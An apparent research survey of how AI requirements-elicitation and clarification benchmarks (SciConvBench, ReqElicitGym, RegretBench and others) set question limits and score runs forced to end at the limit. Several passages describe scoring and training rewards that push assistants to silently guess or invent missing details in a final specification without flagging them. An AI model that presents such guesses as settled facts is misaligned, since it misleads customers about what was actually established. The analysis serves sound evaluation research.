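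The results for the notes levelled off before the system had collected all the available information. With 3,000 visits at each limit of one, three and five questions, it could have asked 27,000 questions about the notes, but it asked 9,088. The same system scored 97.4 when the researchers gave it the correct note to work from. It stopped asking while about half of the facts were still missing, so a higher limit would probably have changed little.

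Tests in other settings show similar patterns. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), success on airline and retail tasks peaked at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell. Raising the limit from 6 to 16 also cut the agent's total steps from 26.5 to 23.6 because, with better information, it took fewer unnecessary actions. Above 16, the number of steps rose again and success did not improve. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers software tasks, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the share of questions the user could answer fell.

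### Long interviews that find little

ReqElicitGym uses only one limit, 20 turns, but its results show that the length of an interview is only weakly related to how much the assistant learns. In the interviews that Jin and colleagues ran, GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns and uncovered 13% of the hidden requirements, while DeepSeek V3.2 uncovered 32% in little more than half as many turns. GLM-4.7 uncovered slightly more than GPT-5.2 in fewer than four turns.

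GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both ended their interviews sooner when they reasoned step by step before each question. GPT-5.2's interviews fell by 12 turns, to 8.12, and its coverage hardly changed, at 11%. DeepSeek's interviews fell by six turns, or half, and its coverage dropped to 19%. Each website has about six hidden requirements, so GPT-5.2 found about 0.1 fewer requirements per website with reasoning, and DeepSeek found 0.8 fewer.

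Reasoning changed both how soon DeepSeek stopped and which questions it asked, so its drop in coverage doesn't isolate the effect of stopping earlier. The share of its probing questions that uncovered a requirement rose from 47% to 62%. Separating the two effects would require letting DeepSeek reason while keeping it asking for 11 turns.

Based on these figures, a new limit would also affect the models unevenly. Raising it to 40 would give GPT-5.2 another 20 turns of mostly fruitless questions and barely affect the others. Lowering it to eight would cut short most of DeepSeek's interviews, which were the most productive, but few of GLM-4.7's.

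Better questions can also shorten a conversation with real people. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about details missing from image requests, then tested it in 456 sessions with 76 people who were trying to match a reference picture. The trained model asked fewer questions than the untrained one, and the resulting pictures came closer to the reference.

### Raising a limit, forcing questions and cutting a recording short

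Researchers can study the number of questions in several ways, and the resulting graphs look alike even though they answer different questions.

The Lean and clinical studies raised the maximum number of questions and let the assistant decide when to stop. A benchmark builder can use their results to predict how a higher limit will affect scores, but not to measure how much a fourth or tenth question helps, because the assistant chooses which tasks get that many. If it asks ten questions only on the hardest tasks, those long dialogues will have low scores even if every question helped.

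*Clarify-Then-Search* instead forces the assistant to write exactly one, two or three questions, so its scores measure the effect of the number of questions, including ones the assistant would not have chosen to ask. This is the wrong measure for a product that stops asking on its own, because its users would never see those extra questions. *Eliciting Specifications* mentions another design, in which the dialogue randomly ends or continues after each exchange. Comparing runs randomly stopped after three questions with runs that continued to a fourth would measure the value of the fourth question on similar tasks.

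The method that takes the least computation is to run everything once with a high limit and calculate what the score would have been at lower limits. *OFFICETOWN* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this for general office work, such as reconciling accounts or designing a mechanical fixture. It gave AI agents up to 48 turns on each of 406 tasks, where a turn is one response from the model and can include several actions. To plot the score at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns, it counted an agent's final score if the agent had finished by then and zero otherwise. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 points out of 100 by turn 16, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by turn 24 and Kimi-K2.5 by turn 42.

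Such a curve shows how quickly agents finish when they have 48 turns. It can never fall, because finished tasks only add to the total, so it cannot reveal any harm from extra turns. It also does not predict scores under a real limit of 16 turns. An agent with a nearly complete spreadsheet at turn 16 counts as zero, although it might have submitted the spreadsheet if it had been about to run out of turns. Wei and colleagues note that they did not rerun any tasks with shorter limits.

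The clinical system avoids part of this problem because it updates its document after every answer, so there is always a document to score. Cohen and colleagues replayed their five-question runs and stopped each one at the first question above a certain difficulty. For visit notes, nearly all of the gain came from simple questions that asked for a yes or no, or a single fact. Diagnosis codes kept improving with harder questions, such as those offering several options.

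Shortened recordings can also mislead if the assistant knew the limit, since it may have planned for it. *Clarify-Then-Search* tells its assistants how many questions to write and to put the most important one first. ERNIE's first question was purely about the region in 136 of the 518 cases when it could ask only one question, but in only 54 when it could ask two. Claude's count rose from 148 to 198. Cutting the longer lists down to their first question would therefore not have reproduced the one-question test.

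### The same limit with a vaguer user

The same question limit can be generous with one simulated user and tight with another, because a vague answer uses up a question without revealing anything. In RegretBench, for example, the vague user lengthened the interviews of both assistants that Ta and colleagues tested with it.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an assistant needs four details, always asks about the right one and repeats the question if the answer is vague. A clear user gives the detail 90% of the time and a vague user 50% of the time. The chance of getting all four details is then:

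| | 5 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear user | 92% | over 99% |
| Vague user | 19% | 83% |

The assistant is equally skilled in all four cases. Doubling the limit from five questions to ten raises the score by 8 points with the clear user and 64 with the vague one. Vagueness lowers the score by 73 points under the short limit and 17 under the long one. A builder who tested only the clear user would conclude that five questions were enough.

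Not all real assistants persist like this. In ReqClarifyBench, GPT-5.6-Sol kept asking questions when the user was vague, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds whether or not the user was vague. A limit of five would hardly affect Gemini. It would stop GPT-5.6-Sol early only with the vague user, where its persistence distinguishes it from Gemini.

Changing the model that plays the user can have a similar effect even when the instructions stay the same. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, this caused between 11% and 14% of questions to change from getting a usable answer to getting "unknown", or the reverse. If the assistant can ask only one question, such a change determines whether it learns anything. If it can ask three, it may still get a usable answer to another question, so the choice of simulated user should matter less.

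Testing this properly requires varying the user and the question limit together. RegretBench varies only the user, with a limit of five questions, and the Lean study uses the same simulated developer at every limit. Pranav M R and colleagues vary the limit and the user's patience, but in their design patience determines how many questions the user will answer, so it acts as a second limit.

A crossed test would use two simulated users with the same hidden specification. One gives each detail as soon as the assistant asks for it, and the other answers vaguely at first and gives the detail when the assistant follows up. Each assistant would interview both users about every case, once with a limit of 5 questions and once with a limit of 20. It should be free to stop early, and the researchers should either tell it the limit in every run or in none. Writing *V* for the score with the vague user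 and *C* for the score with the clear one, the joint effect is

(*V*₂₀ − *V*₅) − (*C*₂₀ − *C*₅)

If this is large and positive, the short limit was penalising the assistant for the user's vagueness. If it is near zero but the vague user lowers the score at both limits, allowing more turns won't fix the drop. The assistant may be giving up too soon, as Gemini seems to, or the user may be withholding details however well the assistant asks. The number of questions in each run and the share of runs that reach the limit would help to distinguish these two explanations.

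The test needs many cases because the joint effect combines four measured scores. The calculation used for the SciConvBench swap puts the effect's standard error at about 5 percentage points with 400 cases and 10 with the 101 in ReqElicitGym. Testing whether the effect differs between two assistants takes twice as many cases for the same precision. Using the same cases in every combination should reduce these numbers somewhat.

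## Forcing a final specification when the limit is reached

An assistant that is still asking questions at the turn limit has not produced a specification for the judge to grade. SciConvBench, built by Somasekharan and colleagues, makes it write one by adding an order to its instructions that begins "CRITICAL: Time is up. Do not ask any more questions." Under the order, the assistant must write the final specification from the information it has and leave out the tag that normally marks a finished one.

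### Why the order invites guesses

The assistant's instructions before the limit are to continue until nobody would have to make assumptions. The order to stop overrides this but includes no guidance on the gaps that remain. The specification must be a list of plain sentences, such as "Use Y", with no section for open questions either.

The scoring also favours guessing. Suppose the assistant reaches the turn limit without asking which numerical solver to use. If it accurately writes that the choice is still open, the specification leaves a planted gap unresolved and the case fails. If it names a common solver instead, a wrong guess also fails, but a correct guess can count as a silent resolution, which raises the final resolution rate.

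Labelling the guess as an assumption doesn't earn a better mark. In Somasekharan and colleagues' scoring guide, a warning counts only if the assistant gave it before committing to the specification. A customer would much prefer the labelled guess, since the label shows them what to check.

A forced specification can still be a grounded resolution if the assistant had already raised every planted problem and was using its remaining turns on other details.

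However, forcing is not the main cause of silent resolutions, since assistants that stop early evidently make many guesses too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never reached the limit, yet about 10% of its cases with missing information ended in silent resolutions, compared with 6% for GPT-5.2, which reached the limit most often.

### How many runs reach the limit

| Assistant | Missing information | Contradictions |
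|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Somasekharan and colleagues report these shares of runs as forced. GPT-5.2's two figures probably have different explanations. Some cases with missing information have almost as many gaps as the limit allows questions, so an assistant that wastes a few questions runs out of turns. Most cases with contradictions have very few of them, so an assistant that runs out of turns there has either missed one or kept going after finding them all. The researchers attribute GPT-5.2's high shares to a habit of asking one small question after another.

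In other benchmarks, a much higher share of conversations reaches the turn limit. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), which tests a system that questions a simulated patient to reach a diagnosis, 88.9% of cases ran for all 20 turns. GPT-5.2 without explicit reasoning also seems to have used all 20 turns in nearly every ReqElicitGym interview, since the turn counts that Jin and colleagues report are consistent with 100 interviews of 20 turns and one of 18.

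The SciConvBench shares may overstate how often the software had to intervene. The paper counts every run that took 11 turns as forced, yet GPT-5.2's 95th percentile is only ten turns, probably because the percentiles count only questions. The other assistants' figures fit this explanation too. The 95th percentile is exactly ten for every assistant that reached the limit in more than 5% of runs, and the 90th percentile is also ten for those that reached it in more than 10%.

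The published share may therefore include assistants that asked ten questions and were ready to write the specification on the eleventh turn anyway. In a case with ten planted problems, such an assistant could have uncovered all of them with one question each.

The files that Somasekharan and colleagues released for each case might settle this. Only voluntary specifications should carry the completion tag, so anyone could count the voluntary and forced ones if the files preserve the assistant's raw output.

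*Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) has a clearer counting rule. Its agent searches stored records for up to 20 rounds, and a run counts as exhausted only if the agent reaches round 20 without deciding that it has enough evidence. Writing up the result does not count as a round.

### Whether forced runs do worse

Somasekharan and colleagues write that forced finalisation does not, on its own, predict whether the assistant recovers the planted problem. Readers can't check this from the published tables, which don't report forced and voluntary runs separately. Comparing the models' overall results doesn't answer the question either. GPT-5.2 reached the limit most often and had the highest grounded rate on missing information, but it might have done even better in the runs it ended itself.

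A first check would compare the two kinds of run for the same assistant. If *r* is the share of forced runs, *f* their success rate and *v* the success rate of voluntary runs, the overall score is

(1 − *r*)*v* + *rf* = *v* + *r*(*f* − *v*)

The last term is the amount by which the forced runs move the score from the voluntary rate. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calculates this product for answers cut off by a length limit and flags any result of at least four percentage points in either direction. The largest value it reports is about 22 points, for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose cut-off answers passed less often than its complete ones. For GPT-5.2 on missing information, the product would reach four points if forced runs succeeded 23 points less often than voluntary ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference would have to be 31 points.

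Even a large difference wouldn't prove that the forced ending caused it. A case with nine gaps takes more questions than a case with two and is also harder to resolve completely. A fair comparison would match runs by subject and number of planted problems, and score each problem separately so that recovering nine out of ten doesn't count as total failure.

A better test would save each conversation when it reaches the limit and continue it in separate copies. One copy of the assistant would have to write the final specification immediately, while another could ask five more questions first. Because both copies would start from the same case and history, the difference in their results would measure how much the early ending hurt the specification. A third copy could write immediately but with permission to list open questions, which would show how many of the forced guesses come from the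 wording of the instruction.

Some evidence suggests that forced answers are often usable. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tests an agent that answers questions by searching linked data, with a limit of ten tool calls. In the largest set, the agent ran out of calls on 118 of the 258 questions but still answered 164 of the 258 correctly (63.6%). It stopped on its own in the other 140 runs, so at least 24 of the 118 forced answers were correct. This is a search task with no customer, so the result is weak evidence of how often a forced specification would be correct.

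### What each rule rewards

Suppose a case has six hidden requirements and a limit of ten questions. Assistant A asks about four of them, stops, and has a 50% chance of guessing the other two correctly. Assistant B asks about all six, then keeps asking unnecessary questions until the software stops it, and its forced specification is correct. The table gives their expected scores under four rules. The first three score only whether the final specification is right. The 0.2 deduction is an arbitrary example.

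| Rule for unfinished runs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score the forced specification | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Count the run as failed | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Score it and deduct 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score only the requirements elicited | 0.67 | 1.00 |

B did everything the customer needed except stop, and loses to A only under the second rule.

Scoring the forced specification, as SciConvBench does, rewards thorough questioning and good guesses. It does not directly penalize failing to stop, although unnecessary questions lower the separate precision score. This rule suits a product that will cut the interview off and start work anyway.

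Some benchmarks count a run as failed if it reaches the limit, which rewards finishing on time. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning with arguments that later evidence can overturn, marks cut-off answers as incorrect on the grounds that finishing within the limit is part of the task. *DischargeBench* (2026), in which an assistant explains hospital discharge instructions to a simulated patient, treats a conversation that reaches 100 turns as an erroneous session.

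An assistant that knows the limit can get around this rule by writing its specification on the last permitted turn. It may make the same guesses it would have made if forced, but now they can earn full marks, so the rule mainly tests whether the assistant can count turns. If the limit is hidden, the rule penalises assistants for not stopping at a point they could not know about.

*Deducting a penalty* falls between these two. In RegretBench, Ta and colleagues still score the answer but deduct points if the assistant had to be forced to give it. They report only the total of all penalties, so the effect of this one is unknown. They also define a "forced terminal answer rate" but leave it out of their results tables. It can't be calculated from the average number of questions. K2Think V2 averaged 4.08 questions out of a possible five, so anywhere from 8% to 82% of its runs could have used all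 five.

A penalty can also teach a model to guess. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench and trained a model to ask about missing details or false claims. On the last turn of a training conversation, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and another question −2, so even a wrong answer scores higher than a question. This scoring makes sense for the exam questions AskBench is built from, but a model trained this way to write specifications would learn to invent a missing measurement when it should report that it still needs one.

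ReqElicitGym scores only what the assistant elicited, so there is no specification to fill in and no incentive to guess. The assistant also has no reason to stop, since another question can raise coverage but never lower it. GPT-5.2 reached the turn limit in 100 interviews, and this did not lower its coverage. If Jin and colleagues had counted those interviews as failures, its coverage would have dropped from 13% to almost zero.

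*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run's outcome as unknown if the agent reaches a preset number of steps, on the grounds that the limit was fixed in advance and did not depend on how the agent was doing. This is reasonable when the question is how the run would have ended with more time. But dropping these runs and averaging the rest would be a mistake, because weak assistants may reach the limit more often.

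In an extreme example from *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientists' real requests, two models had more than half of their runs cut short and two had none. None of the cut-off runs succeeded, so excluding them would have raised the scores of some of the weakest systems. Two of the models had the same limit on how much text they could process, but one was cut off in 52.8% of its runs and the other in none. How often runs hit a limit can therefore depend as much on the model's behaviour as on the limit.

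### How far the choice could move SciConvBench scores

For cases with missing information, Somasekharan and colleagues give overall grounded rates of 52.7% for GPT-5.2 and 41.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The abstract of their paper describes the 52.7% as a result for fluid mechanics, but the best grounded rate the paper's discussion gives for that subject is 29.8%.)

Suppose the benchmark counted forced runs as failures. If none of them had been grounded, the rates would stay the same. If all of them had been, GPT-5.2 would lose 17.6 points and Gemini 12.9:

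- GPT-5.2 would score between 35.1% and 52.7%.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro would score between 28.8% and 41.7%.

The ranges overlap, so the published totals do not settle which model would lead under that rule.

These ranges are approximate because the share of forced runs covers all cases together, while the overall grounded rates seem to give each of the four subjects equal weight. Gemini's rates for the four subjects, in a separate table, are 18.2%, 29.4%, 53.8% and 65.6%, which average 41.75%. Equal weighting gives the 61 cases on partial differential equations as much influence as the 228 in solid mechanics.

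To avoid the mismatch, the table converts the detailed results for each subject back into numbers of cases. It covers the 570 cases with missing information. The counts of forced runs come from rounded percentages, so they could be off by one or two.

| Assistant | Grounded cases | Forced runs | Grounded rate | Lowest rate if forced runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 260 | 101 | 45.6% | 27.9% |
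| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 209 | 2 | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 191 | 74 | 33.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 179 | 68 | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 161 | 46 | 28.2% | 20.2% |

GPT-5.2 would probably stay ahead of Gemini. The order would reverse only if at least 70 of GPT-5.2's 101 forced runs were grounded and very few of Gemini's 74 were. If the same proportion of forced runs were grounded for both models, GPT-5.2 would lead whatever that proportion was.

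Claude is the more likely of the two to overtake GPT-5.2. It has almost no forced runs to lose, so it would move ahead if slightly more than half of GPT-5.2's forced runs were grounded. That could happen if GPT-5.2 often finds all the gaps and then keeps asking questions. It is less likely if most of GPT-5.2's forced runs involve many gaps, because a few wasted questions would then keep it from raising them all.

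For contradictions, the rule would not change the ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's overall grounded rate is 82.7% and could fall only to 80.6%, while GPT-5.2's is at most 56.0%.

### Reporting the endings separately

Bounds like these are useful when few runs reach the limit, but they soon become too wide to be useful as more runs do. *CleanScore* (2026) tests whether models do better on published test questions than on fresh versions of them. A length limit cut off many answers. For one model, the estimated difference was 1.5 percentage points, but the worst-case bounds ran from −24.5 to +25.8. The paper concludes that only a rerun could resolve this uncertainty, and accepts a rerun as adequate if the limit cuts off at most 1% of answers.

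SciConvBench would be easy to rerun in this way. Across both halves of the benchmark and all five assistants, about 466 of roughly 5,700 runs count as forced. Since the assistants aren't told about the limit, researchers could resume the saved conversations.

Raising the step limit does not always improve results. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests newer models in simulated medical consultations and limits their steps, counting both messages and tool calls. With limits of 32, 45 and 60 steps and then no limit, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 28%, 34%, 32% and 36% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 in 34%, 36%, 40% and 38%. The patient could take only ten turns in every condition, so the comparison tests only the step limit. Both models scored lowest with the tightest limit, but the small differences among the other conditions could be due to chance.

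Whichever scoring rule a benchmark uses, its results should show how the runs ended. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), another test of medical interviews, reports the share of conversations that the assistant ended before the limit. DischargeBench separates conversations that reached the limit from those that a technical failure stopped. A requirements benchmark could publish a table like this for each assistant:

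| How the run ended | Runs | Grounded | Silent | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant finished before the last turn | | | | |
| The assistant chose to finish on the last turn | | | | |
| The software forced a specification | | | | |
| A technical failure ended the run | | | | |

Readers could then choose the rule that suits their use. Someone building a product that ends interviews after ten questions would count the forced specifications, while someone whose customers can always answer another question might look only at the runs the assistant ended itself and how many there were.
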